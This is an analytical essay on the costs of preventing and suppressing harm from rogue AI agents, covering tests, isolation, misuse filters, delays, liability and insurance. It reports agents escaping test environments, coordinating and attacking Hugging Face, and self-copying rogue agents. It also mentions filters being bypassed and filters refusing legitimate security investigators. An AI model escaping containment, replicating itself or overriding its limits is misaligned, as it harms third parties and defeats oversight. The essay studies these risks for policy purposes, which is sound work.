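Most of the cost of prevention recurs, because a developer has to take precautions with every test of each new model. OpenAI could have prevented the Hugging Face intrusion by stopping one test, but a developer can't know in advance which test will go wrong.

| Measure | Paid once | Paid repeatedly |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Designing the tests | Running them on each new model and replacing those that have become too easy |
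| Isolated test environments | Building the environment | Watching it and fixing new flaws |
| Safety training | Developing a method | Applying it to each new model |
| Misuse filters | Building the filter | Screening every request and refusing some harmless ones |
| Protecting model parameters | Secure buildings and hardware | Guards, audits and slower work for staff |
| Delay | Nothing | Lost time whenever a developer postpones a model |

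### Tests and the places where they run

Public testing has the clearest price. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the main US government body for assessing new models, has had an operating budget of $15 million. The think tank IFP estimates that CAISI needs at least $84 million a year to carry out all its duties in this area under the government's AI Action Plan. Those duties include writing standards and monitoring the field, so testing alone would cost less. It is unclear whether CAISI has received the extra money. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described it as a tiny division with no permanent leader that had stopped publishing its research.

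In the earlier model, preventing one new rogue agent saves $6,250. CAISI would have to prevent about 13,400 a year to justify its $84 million budget, but only 5,200 appear each year in the model. Preventing ordinary scam agents therefore wouldn't justify the budget. Preventing five incidents a year like the Hugging Face intrusion would, if each cost $20 million. CAISI also looks for dangers unrelated to rogue agents.

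Developers do most of the testing themselves. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), safety claims about AI systems still rest entirely on companies' own evaluations or on outside testers the companies choose. This costs the public little, but a company that pays for a test also decides what to do about a bad result.

Tests can also cause the incidents they are meant to prevent, as OpenAI and Anthropic both found, so the cost of a hacking test should include a safe place to run it. This can be expensive when the agents look for unknown flaws. OpenAI's new controls add 20% to the cost of some parts of training. At that rate, a phase that used $50 million of computing would cost another $10 million each time it ran. Isolation can also make a test less realistic, since many real tasks involve searching the web or downloading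 software.

### Safety training

Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and stay within its instructions. Good figures on its cost are hard to find, partly because the same training often makes a model more useful and the two purposes are hard to separate. Staff numbers give a rough idea. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance its models' capabilities to alignment and related work. If each employee costs $1 million a year in pay and computing, Anthropic gives up more than $100 million a year of other work.

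The effect of safety training depends on who controls the model. In Palisade's tests, refusals prevented a little over half of the copies that GPT-5.4 would otherwise have made, but a criminal can train refusals out of an open-weight model. Safety training should do better against accidents, because a company has no reason to remove it from its own agents.

### Misuse filters

A misuse filter reads users' requests and the model's answers, and blocks exchanges that look dangerous. The best measurements come from Anthropic's researchers. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set out to replace a filter that added 23% to the computing the unprotected model needed and refused 0.38% of ordinary requests.

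The filter works in two stages. The first uses numbers that the main model already produces while writing its answer, so it adds almost no computing. It can flag exchanges on weak evidence because it refuses nothing and only passes doubtful exchanges to a slower, more accurate second stage. The filter blocks 0.05% of ordinary requests. It uses about 3.5% as much computing as the previous generation of filters, which would be about 0.8% of the computing needed to run the model if the older filter added 23%.

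The table applies these rates to a hypothetical company that handles a billion requests a day and spends one cent on computing for each. Each blocked request costs a user 20 cents' worth of time.

| | Earlier filter | Newer filter |
|---|---|---|
| Extra computing | 23% | About 0.8% |
| Cost of that computing per year | $840 million | $29 million |
| Requests blocked per day | 3.8 million | 500,000 |
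| Cost to users per year | $277 million | $37 million |

Users lose more from the newer filter than the company does, so a developer that looks only at its computing bill will underestimate the losses a filter causes.

Testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking the new filter, and none found a method that drew detailed answers to all eight target questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Experts outside the paid testing programme did defeat an earlier two-stage version, but they needed a lot of effort and automated tools. An attacker who gets past a filter may also end up with a much weaker assistant, because the tricks used can make the model less capable. When the researchers had Claude Opus 4 answer a set of hard science questions using two such tricks, its score fell from 74% to 49% with one and 32% with the other.

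These figures probably overstate how well filters would work against rogue agents. Very few honest people need detailed instructions for a nerve agent, but security staff ask many of the same questions as intruders, and the Hugging Face investigators had their requests refused for that reason. Fraud is even harder to filter, because a romance scammer's message can look like any other affectionate message. Filters are far from complete even for violent attacks. In November, investigators from the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government, got detailed plans for terrorist attacks from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, according to Dille (2026), in *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds*.

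### Protecting the parameters

A thief who copies a hosted model's parameters can run the model without filters, logs or the risk of a ban. Figures on the cost of preventing this are hard to find, and developers would pay for much of the protection anyway because the parameters are their most valuable property.

Protecting any one model loses its value once an equally good open-weight model is available, which may happen soon. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that American companies are rarely more than 6–12 months ahead of Chinese models, many of which are open-weight. If a theft added 20 rogue agents a week for nine months, preventing it would save about $4.9 million in the earlier cost model. That wouldn't pay for much of a security department, so the public case for strict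 protection must depend on rarer and more serious dangers.

### The delays of 2026

Anthropic has postponed the pretraining of its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said the company wanted time to improve its alignment work and the security of its model's parameters, and that no incident had prompted the delay. OpenAI also paused training over the summer, but only after its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

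Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used a model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to estimate that Anthropic's six-week postponement of a training run delays dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. He thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The delay is so short because research continues in the meantime. Staff keep finding better methods with help from existing AI models, so a run that starts in January can begin from a better position than one that started in November.

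Waiting before using a new model for research would have a larger effect. Anthropic has promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using its new frontier models to help develop more capable ones, and Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to estimate the effect on a different milestone, superintelligence.

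| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week postponement of one training run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Automation of nearly all office work | About 4 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60–90-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
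| 60–90-day wait for every new model | Automation of nearly all office work | 3.5–5 months |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days |

The delay grows for later milestones, presumably because each generation of models contributes less to developing the next and the lost time accumulates. All these estimates come from versions of one model, so their rough agreement doesn't independently confirm them. Lifland also warns that his figures are medians of very wide ranges.

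If dangerous capabilities would cost society $1 billion a year, delaying them by two and a half days would avoid about $7 million of harm. Any further benefit depends on what Anthropic achieves in the six weeks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei argues for slowing down because risk prevention needs time to keep up with capabilities, and a better-secured model could be worth far more than the days gained. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, was less satisfied with an earlier slowdown at Anthropic. He told Fortune (2026) that companies should use the extra time to put serious preventive controls in place, which he thought were still missing.

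### Putting a price on lost time

The cost of a delay to the developer depends mostly on whether the model's successor is delayed too. Suppose a model would bring in $100 million a week of extra profit for 40 weeks, until its successor replaced it. If the successor still arrives on its original date, a six-week delay costs six weeks of profit, or $600 million. If the successor is also delayed by six weeks, the developer earns the same $4 billion six weeks later, which costs only about $23 million at a 5% annual discount rate.

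Competition could make the cost much higher. If rivals took customers during the delay who would have brought in $20 million a week for two years, the developer would lose another $2.1 billion. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But much of what one company loses this way goes to another, so a company and a government could both be right while reaching very different estimates of what the same delay costs.

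Users also go without the benefits of a better model while they wait for it. A full estimate would add their losses and subtract the harm the model would have done in the meantime, though both numbers are guesses. It should also allow for the chance that caution saves time later. IFP argues that reducing risks may be a precondition for sustaining rapid progress, and that AI research under deliberate limits could still move much faster than it does today. A developer that has to stop training for two weeks after an incident, for example, might have done better to slow down beforehand.

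Investors did not seem to expect a large loss. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to Reuters figures cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. One morning's price is weak evidence, though, because the same essay proposed new laws that would also bind Anthropic's competitors.

### A $10 billion research programme

Of all forms of prevention, research comes closest to a true upfront cost, because every developer can adopt a technique that works at little further expense. The break-even method described earlier can show what a $10 billion research programme would have to achieve to justify its cost.

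The result depends on how much harm AI incidents would otherwise do, how soon the research produces something useful, and how long its benefits last. The table uses invented inputs and assumes that a government spends the $10 billion at the start, the benefits last ten years, and the discount rate is 5%.

| Yearly cost of AI incidents without the research | Share it must prevent if it works at once | Share it must prevent if it takes five years |
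|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | 65% | 83% |
| $20 billion | 6.5% | 8.3% |
| $200 billion | 0.65% | 0.83% |

If the harm were $2 billion a year, the programme would be unlikely to pay for itself. If it were $20 billion a year, the programme would have to prevent about one-twelfth of it, even if it took five years to work. That seems achievable for a large programme but far from certain. Jackson cites estimates that a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike in 2024 cost American firms more than $5 billion and the world about $13 billion. Preventing two accidents of that size would save American firms alone roughly enough to cover the programme's $10 billion cost, before discounting.

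The programme's cost looks small compared with the risk of a disaster that kills many people. Jones starts from the money people accept for taking small risks with their lives, which implies that avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth about $100,000 per person. In most of the scenarios he considers, this justifies spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk, even without counting future generations. For the United States that is more than $310 billion a year, and $10 billion would be about 3% of that. But his calculation depends on how effective the spending is, and a government can't easily find enough good researchers to spend $310 billion well.

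### Before an open-weight release

Prevention matters most before a developer publishes a model's parameters. If a hosted model turns out to be too good at fraud, its developer can retrain it, add a filter or withdraw it. Once people have downloaded a model, the developer can publish a safer version, but anyone who has the original can keep using it.

The same mistake can therefore cost much more in an open-weight model. In this example, a flaw that nobody noticed before release leads to 20 extra rogue agents a week, each costing the usual $6,250. A test would have had a one in five chance of finding the flaw.

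| | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| How long criminals can use the flaw | 4 weeks, until the developer fixes it | 2 years, until better models replace this one |
| Extra rogue agents | 80 | 2,080 |
| Cost to society | $500,000 | $13 million |
| Value of the test | $100,000 | $2.6 million |

A $1 million test would be well worth its cost for the open-weight model but not for the hosted one. The developer should also test a version of the model with its refusals removed and with good tools, since that is what a criminal will use. Even this will miss something, because people keep building better scaffolds after a release, so a model that is harmless when it comes out may be more dangerous a year later.

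A developer gives up fairly little by postponing an open-weight release as a precaution. It can host the model for a few months, see what people do with it, and then publish the parameters. It can't take the parameters back once they are published, so waiting has some value even when the model will probably turn out to be safe.

A good argument against withholding open-weight models is that they also help defenders. Hugging Face relied on one when hosted models refused to help. Withholding a model also achieves little if a similar one is already available. If a competitor would publish an equivalent three months later, withholding the model prevents only 13 weeks of extra rogue agents, and the benefit falls from $13 million to $1.6 million.

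### Why prevention leaks

Criminals can respond to one developer's precautions by using another developer's model. If a measure would stop 50 of the 100 weekly arrivals, but the criminals behind 30 of them switch to a model without it, the measure prevents only 20. The saving falls from $16.25 million a year to $6.5 million. Preventing accidents is much less subject to this problem, because keeping OpenAI's agents in bounds doesn't make Google's agents more likely to escape.

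With open-weight models, a single careless developer can undo much of the others' work. If ten developers each have a 10% chance per year of publishing a dangerous model, the chance that at least one does so in a given year is 65%. If five of them adopt strict tests that lower their own chance to 1%, the combined chance falls only to 44%. If the other five join, it falls to 10%. The last few developers to join therefore reduce the risk more than the first few, but they are also likely to be the hardest to persuade.

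*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, describes intense competitive pressure on every company and country not to slow down alone. Anthropic has said that a pause would hold only if the leading laboratories took part and could credibly show that they had slowed, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. Lifland argues that making the risks very small would take years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China.

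Preventive controls also become less effective over time, as capabilities get cheaper and more developers can reproduce them. Sytsma concludes that export controls and similar tools can delay the spread of a capability but may not contain it permanently. He suggests that, in the long run, who has the models matters less than whether people can use them to cause harm. That favours measures such as patching vulnerable software, which work regardless of whose model the attacker uses.

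### Normal accidents

Jackson's case against relying on prevention would apply even if every developer took part. It rests on Charles Perrow's claim that some accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly coupled systems. In *Normal Accidents*, Perrow traces disasters to the structure of a system rather than to individual mistakes. In a complex system, small failures can combine in ways that nobody foresaw. If the parts are also tightly coupled, so that a failure in one quickly affects the next, people have no time to work out what is happening.

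Jackson thinks AI agents make both conditions worse. Agents are hard to predict and act faster than people can follow, and companies are adding them to systems that were already complex. Those systems are also more interconnected than they were when Perrow wrote. Jackson therefore tells governments and companies to assume that "normal AI accidents" will keep happening.

The Hugging Face intrusion partly fits this description. FAI's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) applies Perrow's term to it and quotes one agent's message to the others, "We are stuck. Perhaps answer online?" Impossible tasks, an unintended way to exchange messages and unknown software flaws combined in a way OpenAI had not planned for. But the company also had six weeks of warnings and several chances to stop. Anthropic's and Meta's incidents fit even less well, because somebody forgot to close an internet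 connection, which is an ordinary mistake with a standard remedy.

Perrow's theory also does not predict how often accidents will happen or how bad they will be, and prevention can change both. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, accepts that nobody can reduce the risks to zero but thinks the right choices can make them very small. "Very small" is optimistic given the leaks, but prevention can be worthwhile without achieving that. If there would otherwise be fifty incidents a year at $20 million each, preventing thirty of them and halving the cost of the rest would reduce the annual total from $1 billion to $200 million.

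Jackson's own reasoning supports this reply. He shows that a country whose AI incidents cost it 5% less than a rival's can eventually overtake that rival, even if it starts using advanced AI later. The effect can be large when costs are close to benefits. If AI brings a country $100 billion a year in benefits and $98 billion in costs, cutting the costs by 5% raises the net gain from $2 billion to $6.9 billion.

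He also suggests how to keep accidents small. Companies can loosen the links between systems, leave enough slack for people to notice a misbehaving agent before the damage spreads, and keep agents out of places where the links have to be tight. These measures also make agents less useful, because some of their most valuable uses depend on the speed and close connection that make accidents worse. A bank that delays every large transfer by an agent for an hour will lose less money to rogue agents, but it will also lose some customers who want immediate transfers.

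## Who pays for prevention and for clean-up

OpenAI could have prevented the Hugging Face intrusion, but Hugging Face and its users had to do much of the clean-up. Their costs are an externality, a cost that falls on people other than those whose decision caused it. Developers and deployers (companies that put agents to work) pay to test and monitor their own agents. If an agent does harm anyway, victims lose money, banks and hosting companies handle complaints, and taxpayers fund the police.

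### A firm that bears a tenth of the harm

Suppose a developer's agents would do $10 million of harm a year, and the developer bears a tenth of any harm through settlements, repairs and lost customers. The developer can choose from four measures, again with invented prices.

| Measure | Cost per year | Harm prevented per year | Developer's saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking that test environments are sealed | $100,000 | $4 million | $400,000 |
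| Monitoring agents day and night | $500,000 | $3 million | $300,000 |
| A second barrier around every test | $800,000 | $1.5 million | $150,000 |
| Human approval of every outside connection | $1 million | $500,000 | $50,000 |

Only the check on test environments saves the developer more than it costs. For society as a whole, monitoring and the second barrier are also worth buying. The developer saves $850,000 a year by leaving them out, but this costs everyone else $4.05 million.

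The developer would take much better precautions even if it bore only part of the harm. Monitoring becomes worth buying once the developer bears about 17% of the harm, and monitoring alone achieves most of the possible improvement. The second barrier is worth buying only if the developer bears a little over half.

Suppression has the same problem. A hosting company that answers abuse reports quickly mainly protects strangers, as does an internet provider that quarantines infected customers. If governments leave suppression to these companies, there will probably be too little of it, too.

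Some victims can also defend themselves much better than others. In *Who Pays?*, Surnow expects small firms and foreign firms to suffer most from AI-powered attacks. For two months after Anthropic released its Mythos model, only about 50 organisations could use it to find flaws in their own software, and the later expansion to about 200 still favoured multinationals. Such limits leave small firms without one of the best defensive tools.

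### What cybercrime costs besides the stolen money

The most useful framework for these costs comes from *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime*, a 2012 study that Anderson, Barton and colleagues wrote at the request of Britain's Ministry of Defence. The right-hand column applies the study's categories to an agent that cheats a pensioner out of $185.

| Category | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
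| Criminal revenue | The criminal's gross takings | The $185 |
| Direct losses | Everything the victim loses | The $185, plus hours spent with the bank |
| Indirect losses | Costs to society that do not belong to a particular victim | Other pensioners stop banking online |
| Defence costs | Efforts to prevent and fight the crime | Spam filters, fraud checks, takedowns and policing |

The last three categories add up to the total cost to society. Criminal revenue does not count separately, because the victim's direct losses already include it. Defence costs include antivirus software, takedowns and police work, so they combine spending on prevention and suppression.

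Anderson and colleagues' best-known example is a botnet that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010. It earned its owners about $2.7 million, while the world probably spent more than $1 billion to prevent spam. If a third of that spending was due to this botnet, each dollar its owners earned cost other people more than $120. This ratio is very uncertain. MIT Technology Review's *No One Knows How Much Cybercrime Really Costs* (2016) cites an estimate of $20 billion a year for the total cost of spam.

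Criminals can impose enormous costs for a small profit, as spammers did, so an agent that earns only a few hundred dollars a week could still be very expensive for society. Spam filters may still have been worth the money, because without them the spammers would have reached more buyers and earned more.

Anderson and colleagues estimated that criminals earned perhaps a couple of dollars per citizen per year from all the new types of computer crime combined, while indirect and defence costs were at least ten times as high. Tax and welfare fraud, by contrast, took hundreds of dollars per citizen, much more than was spent on defending against it. A 2019 follow-up, *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime*, found much the same pattern, although about half of all property crime had moved online by then.

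British businesses with employees spend more on defence against fraud than they lose to it. Professional Security reports that they spent about £3.6 billion on defence in a year, compared with £0.8 billion in losses and lost output and £0.2 billion on responding to fraud. Losses are presumably low partly because the defences work.

### Whether to spend more on catching criminals

Both studies conclude that society should spend less on defences such as antivirus software and firewalls, and more on catching criminals. The 2012 study estimated that the world spent about $400 million a year on law enforcement against cybercrime, compared with $3.4 billion on antivirus software alone. A few gangs were behind many of the incidents, so arresting them could prevent more crime than protecting every computer separately.

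Governments have been slow to take this advice. In Britain, 4,816 fraud offences led to a charge or summons in 2022, down from 6,402 five years earlier, according to the National Audit Office's *Progress combatting fraud*. The government's latest fraud strategy comes with £250 million over three years. In *Stop! What should organisations Think of the new UK Fraud Strategy?*, the law firm CMS contrasts this with the £14 billion that fraud costs each year.

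British banks fund a specialist police unit. UK Finance, the banks' trade association, reports in its *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) that the unit prevented £273 million of theft in 2025, up from £64.9 million in 2024. The unit's total since 2004 is just over £1 billion, so more than a quarter of it comes from 2025 alone. This suggests that the 2025 figure depends heavily on a few large cases or on how the unit values them.

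The case for arrests applies well to agents run by criminals, and may be stronger there because one person can run many agents. In the earlier model, someone who launches two agents a week costs society $650,000 a year. An investigation that costs less than this would pay for itself within a year if the operator stops and nobody takes over the business, but the evidence from booters suggests that someone often takes over.

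When an agent goes rogue by accident, there is still a company to hold responsible, even if there is no criminal to arrest. Investigators can establish what the company knew, and courts can make it pay. Like an arrest, this might give the people who could have prevented the incident a reason to prevent the next one.

The argument fails for a self-sustaining population of agents. Prison can't deter them, and arresting whoever launched the first one wouldn't stop the copies. Response money would have to go towards finding and cleaning the machines the agents use. Notifying people that their computers are infected can be cheap, but it doesn't by itself clean the machines. Anderson and colleagues describe a German centre that notified 315,518 people in its first year for about €2 million, or roughly €6 each. Conficker infections fell no faster in countries with such centres. Cutting spending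 on software patches and other general defences would be a mistake here, since they work whether or not there is anyone to arrest.

### How much people lose to fraud

The FBI received just over a million complaints of internet crime in 2025, with reported losses of $20.9 billion, up 26% from the year before (PPC Land, *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025*). Fraud accounted for more than $17.7 billion of those losses (HSToday, *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*).

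Complaints that mentioned AI accounted for $893 million in losses, or 4.3% of the total. The FBI applied this label only when the person complaining brought up AI, so the figure leaves out victims who didn't realise they were talking to a chatbot. It may also include some who wrongly blamed AI. Because it includes losses to human scammers who used a cloned voice or a fake video, it isn't an estimate of what rogue agents cost.

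The British figures are much smaller. According to the City of London Police, reports in which victims identified AI as a factor rose from 193 in 2024–25 to 956 in 2025–26, and the losses rose from £1.2 million to £9.6 million. The £9.6 million is about 0.3% of the £3.5 billion in reported fraud losses given in Vixio's *UK’s New Fraud Strategy Represents Renewed Push to Combat its Fastest-Growing Crime*. Differences in how the police collect reports and what victims think to mention probably explain a good part of the gap, since American scammers seem unlikely to use AI more than ten times as much as those who target Britain.

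Even the total for one country depends on what it includes. UK Finance counts £1.28 billion stolen through payment fraud in 2025. The Home Office's *Economic and social cost of fraud 2023 to 2024* puts the cost for England and Wales at £14.4 billion, which includes emotional harm, defence against fraud and the cost of investigations but excludes fraud against the public sector. The ACCC's *Continued action critical to combat fraud* puts Australia's official total of reported scam losses at A$2.18 billion for 2025, up 7.8% in a year but 29.7% below its peak.

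Global totals are far less reliable. In 2009, the security company McAfee put the worldwide cost of cybercrime at $1 trillion. *Measuring Cybercrime* (Clayton, 2012) attributes this figure to "very dubious multiplication". Clayton, who worked on both cost studies, also criticises an estimate that cybercrime cost Britain £27 billion a year. Most of that was for the supposed theft of companies' secrets, which consultants had calculated as a percentage of turnover.

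Surveys can go wrong in a similar way. If researchers ask 2,000 people about their losses and scale the answers up to a population of 250 million, each person stands for 125,000 others. One person who wrongly reports a loss of $80,000 adds $10 billion to the national estimate.

Scaling up reported losses can be reasonable, since many victims never complain to the police. The Consumer Federation of America estimates that Americans lost $148 billion to online crime in 2025, about seven times the FBI's figure (beSpacific, *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes*, 2026). The federation's estimate for AI-enabled fraud, $6.3 billion, is also about seven times the reported amount, so it seems to have used the same multiplier for both. But victims of AI scams could be more or less likely than others to report them, and nobody knows which. Sourbut's claim in defence of suppression,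 that cybercrime costs trillions but remains manageable, therefore relies on a weak cost estimate.

### Making developers or deployers liable

Liability requires a company to compensate people whom its agents harm. This gives the company a reason to prevent harm without requiring a regulator to choose the measures. Developers and deployers should probably share liability, since developers train the model and deployers decide what the agent may do. If either group paid for everything, the other would have less reason to prevent harm, whether by training safer models or by restricting agents' permissions.

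How well liability encourages prevention depends on how often victims can trace the harm to the developer. If they trace one case in five and always win full compensation, the developer in the earlier example pays for 20% of the harm. It would then buy monitoring but not the second barrier. Courts could correct for this by awarding five times the damage, although that would be harsh on a company whose incidents are unusually easy to trace.

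Bankruptcy also limits how well liability deters risk-taking. A company worth $50 million can't pay for a $1 billion disaster, so it has a financial reason to care about only 5% of the loss. Liability is therefore weakest against the most serious risks, especially when the developer is small or has published an open-weight model from a country where victims can't sue.

American law has not settled whether AI developers are liable for what their models do, and cases that could decide this are still under way. Surnow notes that courts and regulators usually pursue the company that attackers broke into. The credit company Equifax, for example, paid $575–700 million in settlements after a data breach, while SolarWinds, whose software spread an attack to its customers in 2020, escaped liability. Surnow compares AI developers with gun manufacturers, which are generally immune when someone uses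 their product to kill but can lose that protection if they knowingly break the rules on sales. On that analogy, developers' liability may depend on whether governments first regulate who can have their models.

The most worrying side effect of liability is secrecy. OpenAI's published account of the Hugging Face intrusion partly supports the lawsuit against the company, so another company might investigate less thoroughly or publish less. Courts could reduce this problem by treating prompt disclosure as a reason to lower damages.

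### Insurance

Insurance can make liability more effective by ensuring that victims are compensated when the responsible company can't pay. Insurers can also charge more to companies with poor controls, much as they charge more to drivers with a record of accidents. But if premiums don't reflect how careful each company is, an insured company has less reason to prevent harm than an uninsured one.

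Insurers have little data for setting those premiums, and agents are hard to insure because so many companies use the same few models. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance per year of a $1 million loss. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about $10 million in claims per year, and $20 million would cover them in more than 99% of years. If a single flaw in a shared model causes all the losses at once, there are no claims in 99% of years and $1 billion in claims in the remaining 1%. The expected loss is the same, but few insurers could pay $1 billion in a single year.

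Insurers may respond by excluding AI incidents or capping what they pay. Governments could promise to cover losses above the cap, as some do for terrorism, but that would shift the largest losses back to taxpayers. Carpenter's proposal that insurers at least price the most severe scenarios would still be useful, since doing so costs little and would show how much cover is missing.

### Making banks and platforms reimburse victims

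Britain has tested this approach on a large scale. Since October 2024, banks and other payment firms have had to refund most people who are tricked into sending money to a scammer's UK account, up to £85,000 per claim. The sender's bank and the recipient's bank each pay half, so a bank that hosts scammers' accounts now shares costs that used to fall entirely on others.

The regulator commissioned Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) to assess the first year. Losses to these scams were £73 million a year (21%) lower than in 2023. Banks' other costs rose by £44–56 million a year, mainly because they spent more on preventing fraud and handling claims, so the net benefit was £17–29 million a year. Banks refunded about the same amount as before because they covered a larger share of smaller losses.

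The falls were largest at firms that had the highest fraud rates before the change, which supports the idea that the new rule caused part of the improvement. But the rule applied to everyone at once, so Frontier Economics had no comparison group. Some scammers also appear to have switched to payments the rule doesn't cover. Scams that sent money abroad grew by £39 million a year. If the rule caused all of that growth, the net result is between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million, even after allowing for an estimated £18 million fall in scams that victims have yet to report.

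The Payment Systems Regulator's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* reports no evidence of reckless behaviour. Critics had predicted that people would become careless if they knew they would get their money back, but only 24% of consumers have heard of the policy, so the finding is a weak test of that prediction.

The banks' main objection is that they pay for scams that start on other companies' services. UK Finance says that 66% of these scams begin online and 17% through phone networks. But in earlier figures cited by Frontier Economics, online platforms accounted for 69% of cases and only 30% of losses, while calls and texts accounted for 12% of cases and 31% of losses. Platforms should arguably pay something, since they can remove a fake advert before anyone sees it, but these figures don't justify making them pay for most of the losses.

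Australia passed an anti-scam law in February 2025 that allows the government to impose duties on banks, phone companies and online platforms. When the 2025 loss figures came out, consumer groups were still complaining that the law was "gathering dust" (quoted in Financial Rights Legal Centre's *Wrong direction*). The law therefore can't yet show whether spreading the cost across more industries works better.

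For scams run by agents, reimbursement has a practical advantage over liability, because victims don't have to prove that an agent was involved or find out who made it. But the developer pays nothing. Reimbursement also doesn't help companies whose servers an agent has broken into, or scam victims who paid in cryptocurrency.

### Reporting laws in California and New York

Reporting laws could provide the evidence that courts and insurers lack, though they don't change who pays. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour reporting deadline. It covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

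These laws are cheap compared with the other options, and they can warn the public about a problem that a company would prefer to keep quiet. A shorter deadline helps people who still have time to protect themselves, but early reports contain more mistakes. Neither deadline would have helped Hugging Face much, because it had removed the agents on 13 July, a week before OpenAI recognised them as its own. Counting from that recognition on 20 July, a report would have been due on 23 July under the New York deadline and on 4 August under the Californian one.

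A report in May, when OpenAI first saw agents reach the internet without permission, would have been far more useful. But a law requiring a report of every such warning sign would produce a great many reports, and the agency receiving them would need enough staff to tell which ones mattered.

The laws also leave out many of the companies involved. A small developer can publish a dangerous open-weight model, and a deployer can give an agent far too much access, without reaching the revenue threshold. SB 53's definition of a critical incident centres on death, injury and catastrophic risk, so an intrusion that only costs a third party a few million dollars might not qualify. For a company with $500 million in revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of a year's sales, and the company may expect to lose more than that from bad publicity if it reports an incident.

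### Costs that nobody counts

No official statistics record losses caused by rogue agents. The closest figures cover fraud that victims connect with AI, and they miss most break-ins and stolen computing power. If an agent uses a company's spare processors at night, the company may notice only a slightly higher electricity bill.

Incident reports rarely include the time people spend protecting themselves, such as the Hugging Face users who replaced their access tokens, or the legitimate agents that companies shut down by mistake. Lost trust is probably a larger omission. Anderson and colleagues estimated that online card fraud cost the world $4.2 billion in 2010, while consumers' and merchants' fear of payment fraud cost about $30 billion, although they considered the second figure highly uncertain. No comparable estimate exists for the losses that arise when people avoid useful agents because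 they have read about rogue ones.

Other costs are easy to count twice. When a bank refunds a victim, the loss moves to the bank, so adding the refund to the victim's loss would double it. UK Finance reports losses before subtracting money that banks later recover. Recovery can make a large difference. In America, the FBI's recovery team froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion in attempted thefts it pursued in 2025, according to PPC Land.

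Companies could fill some of these gaps by publishing how many staff hours and how much computing each incident took, how much business they lost, and who paid.

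## Whether suppression can keep pace

Suppression keeps ordinary cybercrime at a level most societies tolerate. Whether it can do the same for rogue agents depends on how quickly agents become cheaper and more capable, and how quickly the people hunting them improve.

### Why controls weaken on their own

In Sytsma's model, which RAND published in August 2026, governments try to keep a dangerous AI capability away from people they don't trust. Each state, company or criminal group compares the capability's value with the cost of acquiring it. Once a leading developer demonstrates the capability, the cost of reproducing it falls as hardware improves, algorithms become more efficient and knowledge spreads, so more groups find it worth acquiring. Governments will tolerate only some of these groups and have to stop the rest, so the burden of enforcement grows even if the policy stays the same.

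Sytsma finds that enforcement fails only if three conditions hold at once, and that policy can influence two of them. The structure of the model suggests that they are roughly these:

- Falling costs keep adding groups that governments are unwilling to tolerate.
- The cost of enforcement rises steeply with the number of those groups.
- Governments can't or won't increase their spending to match.

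On this reading, policy can most influence how steeply enforcement costs rise and how much money is available. Export controls can slow the fall in acquisition costs, but technical progress will probably continue anyway.

An example with invented numbers shows why the steepness matters. Suppose 10 groups initially want a capability, and governments tolerate all of them. The cost of acquiring it halves every year, and each halving doubles the number of groups that want it. Governments can spend at most $100 million a year on enforcement. They could act against each group separately, at $1 million per group, or use a method that also costs $10 million for the first 10 groups but only doubles in cost when the number of groups quadruples.

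| Year | Groups that want the capability | Groups to stop | Cost of separate action | Cost of the slower-growing method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 10 | $10 million | $10 million |
| 3 | 80 | 70 | $70 million | $26 million |
| 4 | 160 | 150 | $150 million | $39 million |
| 6 | 640 | 630 | $630 million | $79 million |
| 7 | 1,280 | 1,270 | $1.27 billion | $113 million |

The cost of separate action exceeds the budget after about three and a half years, and the cost of the slower-growing method does so after more than six and a half. Doubling the budget extends enforcement by about 11 months with separate action and by two years with the other method, because its costs grow more slowly. An export control that doubles the cost of acquiring the capability adds one year with either method, because that cost takes a year to halve again. If only 100 groups would ever want the capability,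 separate action would never cost more than $90 million, and enforcement could continue indefinitely.

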